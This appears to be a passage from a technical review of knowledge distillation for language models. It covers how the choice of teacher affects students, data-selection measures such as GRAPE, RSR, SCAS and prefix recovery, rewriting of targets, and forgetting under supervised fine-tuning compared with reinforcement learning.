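| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Before training, the students scored 2.5% and 3.4%, so every teacher helped a great deal. But students scored highest when taught by the weakest agent and lowest when taught by the strongest. The five-point difference between the 32-billion-parameter students of Opus and DeepSeek is between four and five tasks, averaged over three trials.

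DeepSeek's runs were the longest, which might have given its students more to learn from. To test this, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then trained one set of students on the shortest successful run for each task and another on the longest. The larger student scored 13.9% after training on the short runs and 12.7% after training on the long ones. The long runs also contained more errors, so practice at recovering from mistakes didn't seem to be what helped.

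A second test of error recovery removed every run in which the terminal had printed an error message. This left 1,700 tasks that all four teachers had solved without an error message. The larger student still scored highest when trained on DeepSeek's runs, at 19.1%, compared with 10.5% when trained on Opus's. Its score with DeepSeek's runs fell by only 1.5 points despite the much smaller dataset, while its scores with the other teachers' runs fell by 4 to 6 points.

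The researchers' own explanation is that DeepSeek checks its surroundings more often. They count how many of an agent's actions follow a command that inspected the file or folder involved. Reading a script before running it counts, while listing an unrelated folder doesn't. Four further experiments bear on this explanation:

- **Choosing runs by how much they check.** From DeepSeek's successful runs on the same hard tasks, the researchers picked those with the most checking and those with the least. The larger student scored 14.6% and 11.8%, respectively, and 13.8% with runs picked at random.
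- **Leaving checks out of the loss.** The student could still read the turns in which DeepSeek only looked around, but no longer trained to write them. Its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. This also removed 40% of the turns it trained on, so the researchers ran a fairer version that left out equal numbers of turns. Leaving out relevant checks lowered the score to 17.2%, and leaving out other checks lowered it only to 19.7%.
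- **Training on failures.** With 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs, the larger student scored 16.1%, slightly more than with 8,100 successful runs from Opus. The smaller student managed only 3.5%.
- **Asking Opus to check.** The researchers told Opus to inspect the relevant files thoroughly before changing anything. The share of its actions that followed a relevant check rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose by four points to 19.5%.

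The last experiment is the most convincing because the teacher and tasks stayed the same. The measure of checking can't fully explain the students' scores, though, because the prompted Opus checked about as often as Qwen3.5-Plus but its student scored 2.3 points higher.

Opus may check files less because it is good at guessing what they contain. A weaker student that copies this habit will guess wrong. The teacher would then be acting on knowledge the student lacks, like the expert who always opens the box with the prize. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, since Yang and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to write the tasks, and a model may find it easier to guess the layout of files it designed. Skipping the checks also lowered Opus's own success rate, which rose from 88.7% to 95.4% with the new instructions.

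DeepSeek's runs were also the hardest for the student to predict. At the end of training, the larger student's loss was 0.18 on DeepSeek's runs and between 0.06 and 0.07 on the others. Yang and colleagues interpret the high loss as a sign that DeepSeek was teaching behaviour the student didn't already have. With only four teachers, the evidence is suggestive, but the most distant targets clearly gave the best result in this case. That is a reason not to choose a teacher solely by how easily the student can predict its runs.

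### Copying the length of a teacher's reasoning

A different strong teacher failed in a study of how models use unfamiliar documents. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,515 public documents and had a model change the names and numbers in them so teachers couldn't answer questions about them from memory. Three teachers then answered the same questions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each teacher's reasoning and answers. They tested the students on CL-bench, where a model must apply the rules and facts in a long document and gets credit only if it meets every requirement.

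| Teacher | Teacher's score (%) | Student's score (%) | Teacher's median reasoning (tokens) | Student's median reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| None (untrained student) | – | 13.7 | – | 3,026 |

Each student reasoned for about as long as its teacher. Kimi-K3 got the best results of any teacher with fairly short reasoning, but its student did no better than the weakest teacher's student.

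In one test question, the model plays a grumpy neighbour who is helping the user install a doorbell. Its instructions say to answer personal remarks gruffly and steer the conversation back to the job. The user has lost a screw and asks whether the neighbour has one at home. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and treated the question as purely practical, missing its personal side. Qwen3.8-2.4T's student used 408 tokens to go through the instructions one at a time, checked whether the question was personal, and met the requirement. Both teachers had passed. A capable teacher may be able to consider all the rules at once, but its student has to write them out.

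Three teachers are too few to establish that length was the cause, especially as the most successful one came from the same family as the student. A later experiment gives the idea some support. Wu and colleagues continued training their best student with reinforcement learning, which raised its score from 22.8% to 24.6% and its median reasoning to about 10,500 tokens. When they added a penalty for long reasoning, the median fell to about 4,000 tokens and the score to 20.9%. But more reasoning didn't always help, as a different reward led to about 14,400 tokens and left the score at 22.8%.

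The teacher's effect partly faded after reinforcement learning. The student that had started with GLM-5.2's answers then scored 24.5%, almost the same as Qwen3.8-2.4T's student. But on a related benchmark about everyday situations, GLM-5.2's student scored 9.1% and Qwen3.8-2.4T's scored 13.8%. The researchers didn't report the same experiment with Kimi-K3's student.

### When the stronger teacher wins

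The evidence from small models looks weaker when compared with the students' scores before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiments of Li and colleagues with the same data and added the scores the students had before this training. In most cases, training had made the student worse, so the original comparison largely showed which teacher did less harm. The students had already learned a good deal of mathematics from their developers' training, and 7,500 more solutions added little.

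Kajitsuka and colleagues also report that an earlier strategy for closing the gap, apparently mixing traces, worked mostly because of training settings that updated the student's weights fewer times.

They also object to how the problems were chosen. Li and colleagues kept only those that both teachers solved, which makes it easier to compare the quality of the solutions. But a developer would normally use every correct solution available, and a stronger teacher supplies more of them, including solutions to harder problems.

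For a more realistic test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers scored at least 30 points higher than the students. Training usually helped. They then looked for tasks on which the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost its advantage with larger ones. When the teachers were Qwen models with 14 and 72 billion parameters, this happened on 8 of the 11 tasks where training consistently helped. When the teachers differed in trace length, it happened on only 2 of 10. These counts are rough because each task had only about 100 test questions and the researchers ran most comparisons once.

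The exceptions were two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets in the right order, on which one teacher was far more accurate than the other. The more accurate teacher's students did as well as or better than the other's at every size. Most of this advantage disappeared when both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems, so it came mainly from having 1.3 to 1.8 times as much correct data. The extra data is a good reason to choose the stronger teacher, but these results don't show that a student learns more from each of its solutions.

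Other work suggests that the solutions themselves can be better too. For *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter student separately on three reasoning models' answers to the same prompts. On AIME 2024, the student scored 62.7% with QwQ-32B as its teacher, 67.7% with the original DeepSeek-R1 and 73.5% with a stronger version of R1 released a few months later. The newer R1 also gave the best results on AIME 2025 and on a programming test, but on AIME 2025 the student scored three points higher with QwQ as its teacher than with the original R1.

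Results are more mixed for distillation during pretraining. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) paired one 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. The student trained on 50 billion tokens, partly to predict the real next token and partly to match the teacher's probabilities. For each teacher, they tried several weightings of the two goals and kept the best. The table shows some of the resulting changes in accuracy across 15 benchmarks, as a percentage of the student's accuracy without a teacher.

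| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| 30 billion | +1.3 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| 100 billion | +0.7 | +1.9 | +3.3 | +3.2 |
| 300 billion | +1.5 | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.8 |

Stronger teachers mostly gave larger gains, but the trend reversed slightly once the largest teachers had trained on a lot of text. The student scored about 40% without a teacher, so the fall in relative gain from +4.3% to +2.8% in the last column is only about 0.6 percentage points, on the paper's noisiest measure. But the student's perplexity on other kinds of text followed a similar pattern, which makes a real decline more likely.

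These results also show a limit to the scaling law. On new text from the training corpus, the teacher's loss alone predicted the student's gain when the student relied heavily on the teacher, as Busbridge and colleagues had found. But on other kinds of text, smaller teachers that had trained for longer sometimes gave larger gains than bigger teachers with a lower loss. Lu and Liu suggest that the smaller teachers had seen a wider range of text.

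### What might explain the disagreement

Student size explains part of the disagreement, but the amount of data can also affect what a small student learns. DeepSeek's smallest student was half the size of Li and colleagues' threshold, yet it did well on competition mathematics after training on long traces. It had about a hundred times as many examples as their students and started from a model that specialised in mathematics. A small student may therefore need more data and better preparation before a strong teacher's traces become useful. Under the scaling law, too, more training data makes a stronger teacher worthwhile.

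The student's starting score also matters, because a student that already does well at a task can lose more from unfamiliar targets than it gains. This may explain much of the small-model result, but not the results with terminal agents or unfamiliar documents. In both of those studies, the students began with low scores and every teacher raised them, so the strongest teacher did help less.

Using all of the correct data would not have helped Opus much as a teacher either. Opus solved 88.7% of the terminal tasks and DeepSeek solved about 84%, so without the restriction to shared tasks, Opus would have supplied only about 6% more successful runs. That is much smaller than the difference that mattered in the experiments of Kajitsuka and colleagues.

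A better explanation may be that students copy the steps a teacher takes, while benchmarks score the results. The two versions of R1 probably solve problems in much the same way, so the stronger version offers better examples of a method its student can follow. Opus and Kimi-K3 are efficient partly because they skip steps that their students still need. The developer may not need to find another teacher, though. After Yang and colleagues told Opus to check files first, its student came within about one benchmark task of DeepSeek's student.

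## Measures of whether a target suits a student

A developer who looks for the best teacher by trial has to train a separate student on each teacher's outputs. A measurement taken before training would make most of that training unnecessary if it predicted which targets will help. The simplest such measurement is the target's perplexity under the student, which takes one pass over the text to compute.

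### Choosing the most probable answer

In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) present GRAPE, a method that collects answers to each question from several models and keeps the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. They first tried it on about 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Six larger models supplied about ten extra answers per problem, and the researchers discarded the wrong ones. The table gives average scores on mathematics and programming tests.

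| Student | Original dataset | Strongest teacher only | Random answers, three times as many | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Training on the answers GRAPE selected beat training on answers from the strongest teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, for every student. The mix of teachers doesn't explain this, because randomly selected answers also came from a mix of teachers and did worse even with three times as much data.

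A later experiment used 350,000 instructions from public datasets and included the opposite choice. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 30.8 after training on the least probable answers, 32.8 on random ones and 35.9 on the most probable. Mistral and Qwen students showed the same order. (The results table labels the least probable answers "Highest", apparently meaning highest perplexity.)

The benefit was less clear when all the answers came from one teacher. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per instruction from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained Mistral on the most probable one. An automatic judge gave Mistral a win rate of 33.1%, compared with 24.3% when it was trained on ordinary answers from the same teacher. After correcting for answer length, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 28.1%.

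Perplexity also helps predict which whole datasets will be useful. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and 10 datasets. For many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model gave larger gains. Text length and topic similarity predicted gains less well.

This is weaker evidence than GRAPE's, because the datasets differed in much more than perplexity. FLAN, a collection of academic tasks, lowered most benchmark scores, but the format of its answers could be the cause. Harada and colleagues also found that two datasets could have similar effects on one student and conflicting effects on another.

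### Why the most familiar target is not the best

Low perplexity alone doesn't make a target suitable. SFT pushes a target token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gives that token, so text the student already predicts perfectly has the lowest possible perplexity but produces no push.

Training a student on its own samples does not improve it on average unless someone filters the samples. Suppose a student answers a question "Yes" with probability 0.8 and "No" with probability 0.2. Training raises the score for "Yes" by 0.2 on the 80% of samples that are "Yes" and lowers it by 0.8 on the 20% that are "No", so the average change is zero.

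Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each base model, sampled solutions from it and trained a fresh copy on those. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 after training on the samples, compared with 36.8 after training on the original dataset, and two other students also did worse with the samples. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the solutions. The samples could also contain only what the first copy had learned.

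GRAPE avoids this problem because its candidates come from other models, so even the most familiar one usually contains something the student wouldn't have written.

### Unfamiliar but within reach

A measure proposed in 2026 rewards unfamiliarity directly, as long as the target remains among the student's likelier options. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, call this combination informative alignment. Their measure, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR), uses two numbers for each token. Surprisal is −log *p*, the same quantity as the SFT loss. Rank is the token's place when the student's options are sorted by probability, with 1 for the most probable. For a whole reasoning trace,

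$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

and a lower value is better. A token with a probability of 0.99 has rank 1 and a surprisal of 0.01, so taken alone its ratio is about 100. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. If it is the student's second choice, its ratio is 0.43, but if it is the sixtieth, its ratio is 13.

RSR therefore favours a token that contradicts a confident prediction over a surname the student could only guess from hundreds. This makes sense for reasoning traces, where "Wait" may be the student's second choice at a point where it would be useful, but less sense for teaching facts. Yang and colleagues trained their students only on mathematics.

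They had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 problems and trained five base models on each teacher's traces. The table shows six of the teachers and one student, Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Teacher | Student's score | Mean surprisal | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 0.65 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.0 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 48.3 | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Magistral Small | 47.6 | 0.55 | 3.09 |
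| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.7 | 1.36 | 3.83 |

Magistral's traces were the most familiar to the student and GPT-OSS's the least, and both taught it less than Qwen3 8B's did.

The researchers then checked how well each measure ranked all 11 teachers, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. RSR averaged 0.86 across the five students, compared with 0.49 for mean surprisal and 0.23 for the teacher's own accuracy. A crude rule that scores traces by length and by words such as "check" and "perhaps" reached 0.65, so mean surprisal is a weak baseline.

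RSR also worked for choosing individual traces. With 33 candidate traces per problem, choosing at random gave an average score of 44.0 across the students, choosing the most probable trace gave 45.1, and choosing by RSR gave 51.3. But a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher was within a point of the best teacher for every student, and its traces alone gave an average of 50.4. Most of RSR's advantage over random choice may therefore come from avoiding bad teachers. RSR needed only 200 traces per teacher to pick the best or second-best of six candidate teachers for every student.

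### Choosing the answer that is cheapest to learn

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, take nearly the opposite approach and prefer answers that would change the student least. Their method, Student-Centric Answer Sampling (SCAS), estimates how large an update to the weights each correct answer would cause:

$$S=(1-\lambda)\,d_A^2\,\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2+\lambda\,d_A d_Q\,(\mu_A\cdot\mu_Q)$$

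Here *d_A* and *d_Q* are the student's average loss per token on the answer and the question. The vectors *μ_A* and *μ_Q* are the averages of its internal representations of the tokens in each, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The score rises when the student predicts the answer badly. It also rises when the answer's tokens have similar representations, because their updates to the weights then add up.

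For each question, SCAS picks at random from the lowest-scoring fifth of answers. It then trains the student, recalculates the scores and repeats, for three rounds in total. The experiments covered six students and six tasks. Thirty teachers supplied the mathematics answers, and one model supplied ten responses to each open-ended instruction. The table gives five students' averages across the tasks. GRACE, an earlier method, uses the student's gradients to choose a teacher, and RSR here also chooses a whole teacher.

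| Student | SCAS | GRACE | RSR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24.2 | 21.0 | 18.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.4 | 49.1 | 40.4 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.3 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5 | 28.6 | 29.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 30.3 |

The perplexity column probably doesn't refute GRAPE. Hu and colleagues tried selecting both low- and high-perplexity answers, and the reported results seem to come from high perplexity. SCAS's ranking of answers had correlations of 0.78 and 0.84 with the true size of the updates for two students, while perplexity's ranking had correlations of −0.71 and −0.84. Since *d_A* is the logarithm of perplexity, the rankings should not be so strongly opposed if both methods preferred familiar answers. The researchers also tested SCAS without the representation terms, which ranks the answers to a question exactly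 as perplexity does, from low to high. This version did worse than full SCAS, so the representations add useful information beyond likelihood.

The conflict with RSR is harder to resolve. RSR's ranking also correlated negatively with update size, at −0.60 and −0.55, so it tended to choose answers that change the student more. That may suit the base models in the RSR study, which were trained on long traces for eight to ten passes. SCAS started from models that already followed instructions, limited answers to 4,096 tokens and trained for three passes. A large update can improve a student less, and damage it more, when the student can already do the task.

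Some of the students clearly lost ability. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 20.6% on grade-school mathematics after perplexity selection, less than half the 0.5-billion-parameter student's score with SCAS. The main results don't include the students' scores before training, so part of SCAS's lead may come from avoiding such losses.

A related method, *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), estimates how quickly the student would learn each trace and favours those on which the student's loss should fall fastest. A penalty keeps the selection from becoming too narrow. Training on the chosen traces did lower the loss faster, and it produced better students than other selection methods across several models and reasoning tasks.

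### Completing part of a correct solution

Prefix recovery tests whether the student can finish a correct solution that someone else started, whereas the measures above score the text itself. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the student the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a correct solution and sample four continuations from each point. Prefix recovery is the fraction of these 12 continuations that reach the right answer.

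The table gives an example with invented numbers. One student tries to finish two correct solutions to the same problem, each 200 tokens long.

| Solution (invented) | Correct after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 150 | Prefix recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries small cases | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Uses induction | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

The student can finish the induction proof when given most of it, but it can't get through the middle. Suppose it also solves the problem unaided in three of four attempts. Then the opening of the first solution adds nothing, and the opening of the second leaves the student at a point it can't continue from. The formula omits this unaided score, so a high value may only mean that the problem is easy.

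Li and colleagues measured recovery on 1,000 solutions. It averaged 71.0% for a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. They called half of the solutions fragile, and on these, recovery rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest.

They used recovery to predict when a student would benefit from matching the teacher's whole distribution under reverse KL. On olympiad problems, this training raised the 0.6-billion-parameter student's score by 4.3 points and the 1.7-billion-parameter student's by 2.6. It made no difference at 4 billion and lowered the score by 1 point at 8 billion. The pattern fits the prediction, but it could also be explained by a difference in training, since they updated all the weights of the two smaller students and only a small set of added weights in the two larger ones. A better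 test compared reverse KL with ordinary copying on separate groups of solutions. Reverse KL's advantage was 15.8 points for fragile solutions and 8.8 for the others. This result helps in choosing a training method, but it doesn't establish that solutions with high recovery make better targets.

Researchers can also measure likelihood only where the student goes wrong. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) take one of the student's failed attempts and have a teacher write several corrections, usually continuing from the last correct step. Among the correct ones, they keep the one whose first eight sentences are most probable under the student.

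They argue that a score for the whole text hides this difficult transition, because the easier tokens after it dominate the average. For both models tested, students trained with this method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks among those compared. The method also varies the teacher's instructions according to the student's pattern of errors, so the scoring rule may not be the only cause of these results.

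### Rewriting a distant target

Selection can't help if every available answer is unsuitable. An alternative is to rewrite the target in the student's own manner. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a simple procedure:

1. Let the student attempt the problem several times, and keep one of its correct answers if there are any.
2. If it fails, show it the expert's solution, ask it to retell the solution in its own words, and keep a correct retelling.
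3. If that also fails, use the expert's text.

This brings the dataset closer to the student, but unevenly, because problems the student can't solve even when shown the solution keep their original, distant targets. A retelling can also have the weakness noted earlier in expert solutions, since its writer already knew the answer.

Other methods train a separate model to do the rewriting. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains its rewriter with reinforcement learning and uses the original text whenever a rewrite fails a check against the task. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) starts with the student's own reasoning and repairs it using supplied evidence.

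In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) reward their rewriter for text that the student could have predicted without seeing the teacher's trace. If maximised, this reward would produce text that teaches the student nothing. They therefore also penalise any difference between the student's predictions of the final answer after reading the original trace and after reading the rewrite. A rewrite gets no reward if another model finds an abandoned line of reasoning in it.

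Students trained on the resulting dataset did better than students trained on the raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, with substantial gains on tests unlike the training data. Dead ends helped in the Countdown experiment, but the clean solutions there gave no reason for their first move, whereas a rewriter can remove dead ends and still keep the steps that lead to each choice. Luo and colleagues also found that students generally learned more from raw traces without dead ends than from traces with them, although the traces without dead ends may simply come from easier problems.

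*Towards On-Policy SFT* combines rewriting with a change to the loss. The combination generalized about as well as DPO and SimPO, two methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This is a useful result for a method as efficient as SFT, but it doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

### Whether any score works as a threshold

None of these measures has a cut-off that holds across models and tasks. Most only rank the possible targets for one student. On one set of competition problems, the part of the SCAS score that depends on the answer alone averages 1.2 for the smallest Qwen student and 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter student. The larger student's average is 2.6 on a different mathematics dataset. A cut-off that suited one of these cases would accept or reject nearly everything in another.

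RSR values are closer together. The best and fifth-best teachers in the table above differ by only 0.2. The measure is also sensitive to the limit on a token's rank. Lowering that limit from 100 to 50 reduces the average correlation with students' results from 0.86 to 0.70.

Prefix recovery always falls between 0 and 1, so it is the most natural measure for setting a common threshold. However, Li and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3 models and warn that the boundaries may shift with other architectures, sources of solutions or training objectives.

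The measure that works best in one study may not work best in another. Yang and colleagues found that RSR predicted students' results much better than GRACE, but in the SCAS comparison, GRACE led to better results than RSR for four of the five students. These studies also mainly measure what a student gains, and perplexity is only weakly related to the abilities a student loses.

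## Training on a model's own text compared with another's

A model's closest possible training target is text it has just written. Reinforcement learning trains on such text, and it tends to preserve more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. The source of the text might explain the difference, since SFT usually trains on text from another writer. But the two methods also differ in their objectives and in how strongly they update the model.

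### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. For mathematics and science, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts and rewarded only success. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting, because both depend on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a step each update takes.

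Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply in mathematics. Students with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the science questions.

To find out what governs forgetting, the researchers used a toy task simple enough that they could train a network to completion hundreds of times. A small network learned to recognise pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. It labelled a digit by naming any digit that was also odd or also even, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

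Suppose the input is a 4 and any even digit counts as correct. The network gives "4" a probability of 0.4, each other even digit 0.1, and the odd digits 0.2 in total. The nearest distribution that is always correct removes the odd digits and scales up the rest, giving 0.5 for "4" and 0.125 for each other even digit. Its KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. An SFT dataset that labels every even digit "0" is also always correct, but it puts all the probability on an answer to which the network gave 0.1, so the divergence is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30.

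In the toy task, the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same curve fitted both training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

In the most informative test, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when its labels came from whichever correct distribution was nearest to the network's own predictions. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network on both tasks. A fixed set of targets can therefore preserve a network's abilities if the targets are close enough to its own outputs.

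Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution nearest to its starting point. The proof assumes a simpler class of models than neural networks, and it measures distance using KL in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting.

Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, but this does not seem to be why it causes less forgetting than SFT. On the science questions, a version that reinforced correct answers and ignored wrong ones preserved abilities about as well as the full method. An offline method that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

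### Saved samples and fresh ones

In the language-model experiments, the SFT targets came from other models, so they were both off-policy and off-model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, exam questions (MMLU) or Countdown. Some models imitated correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and others imitated correct answers they had written themselves before training began. They trained a third group with reinforcement learning. The table shows the two smallest models' average drop, in percentage points, on tasks outside their training. Negative numbers are gains.

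| Student and training task | 70B model's answers | Own saved answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, exam questions | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, exam questions | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The students' own saved answers did less damage than the larger model's answers on instruction following, but slightly more on exam questions. This fits poorly with the idea that targets near a model's own outputs are safe. Shenfeld and colleagues show that keeping only a model's correct samples gives, of all distributions that are always correct, the one nearest to that model. These students therefore had the nearest correct targets available, yet they still ended up far from their original versions.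 After training on exam questions, the Llama student's KL divergence from its original version was 39.3 with saved answers and 4.1 with reinforcement learning.

The likely reason is that a saved dataset is finite and training repeats it. Suppose a student opens half its correct answers with "First" and half with "Let's", and the one answer saved for a prompt happens to open with "First". Every pass through the data pushes the student further towards "First", until it almost never opens with anything else. If the student generated a new answer for each pass, the pushes towards "First" and "Let's" would cancel on average.

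Chen and colleagues found that training on new samples drawn from the student at the start of each pass was enough to avoid most of the forgetting. In tests on instruction following and exam questions, two Qwen students matched or exceeded the approximate accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task, and forgot at most slightly more than with reinforcement learning. Sampling once per pass also takes less compute than sampling at every update. SFT on answers saved during a reinforcement learning run reduced forgetting too, perhaps because those answers came from many successive versions of the student.

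Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in the experiments, except for Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't compare several answers to the same prompt learned less, but still forgot far less than those trained with SFT.

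Some of the measured forgetting may be shallow. After SFT on Countdown, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, while after reinforcement learning on the same task it was 42.0%. The drop to zero may mean that the model was answering every question as if it were a number puzzle, and a little further training might correct that.

KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here than in *RL's Razor*. The correlation across all models, methods and tasks was 0.52. When two SFT students were compared, the one that had moved further often forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative correlation on another, with only six trained models in each comparison. The divergence is measured on the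 new task, so it can miss changes that affect only old tasks.

Simplified models suggest why training on the student's own text might reduce forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. If the training data contain only the new behaviour, minimizing forward KL moves probability away from the old one, even when the model can represent both. Minimizing reverse KL on the student's own samples can adjust the new behaviour while leaving the old one nearly intact.

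The protection has limits. In a similar simulation by Chen and colleagues, the model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything it already did. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that keeping a model close to its earlier predictions on the current task preserves performance on old tasks only if the new data resemble the old data.

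### Does SFT only memorize?

Researchers also dispute how widely a student can apply what it has learned. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it under changed rules. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the card game and of correct single moves in the navigation task, both under the changed rules.

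| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But the reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already undergone some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilize its output format.

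The main rebuttal is that the prompts are at fault. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles. When the prompt renamed the commands, for instance as 1 to 4, the model solved none.

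The researchers then built a fake version of the game, in which the prompt called for numbers but the program still accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but had learned to ignore the instructions. They had been identical in every training example and so had never helped it predict an answer. When the researchers trained with random command words that changed with each example, the model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with renamed commands.

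Varied prompts helped with harder puzzles only when combined with reasoning traces. Trained on both, the Qwen student solved 40% of puzzles on a larger grid with an extra box, compared with 19% after ordinary SFT and 10% after reinforcement learning. It also solved at least 97% of puzzles with renamed commands, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 55% to 76%.

These results show that SFT can do more than memorize, but not that it is better than reinforcement learning. Some of the reinforcement learning runs were weak, with the Llama version solving only 43% of the ordinary puzzles. SFT also depended on reinforcement learning, because its training traces came from a Qwen3 model that Lin and colleagues had first trained that way on each task. Still, both students learned from text another model had written, and the skill carried over to new rules.

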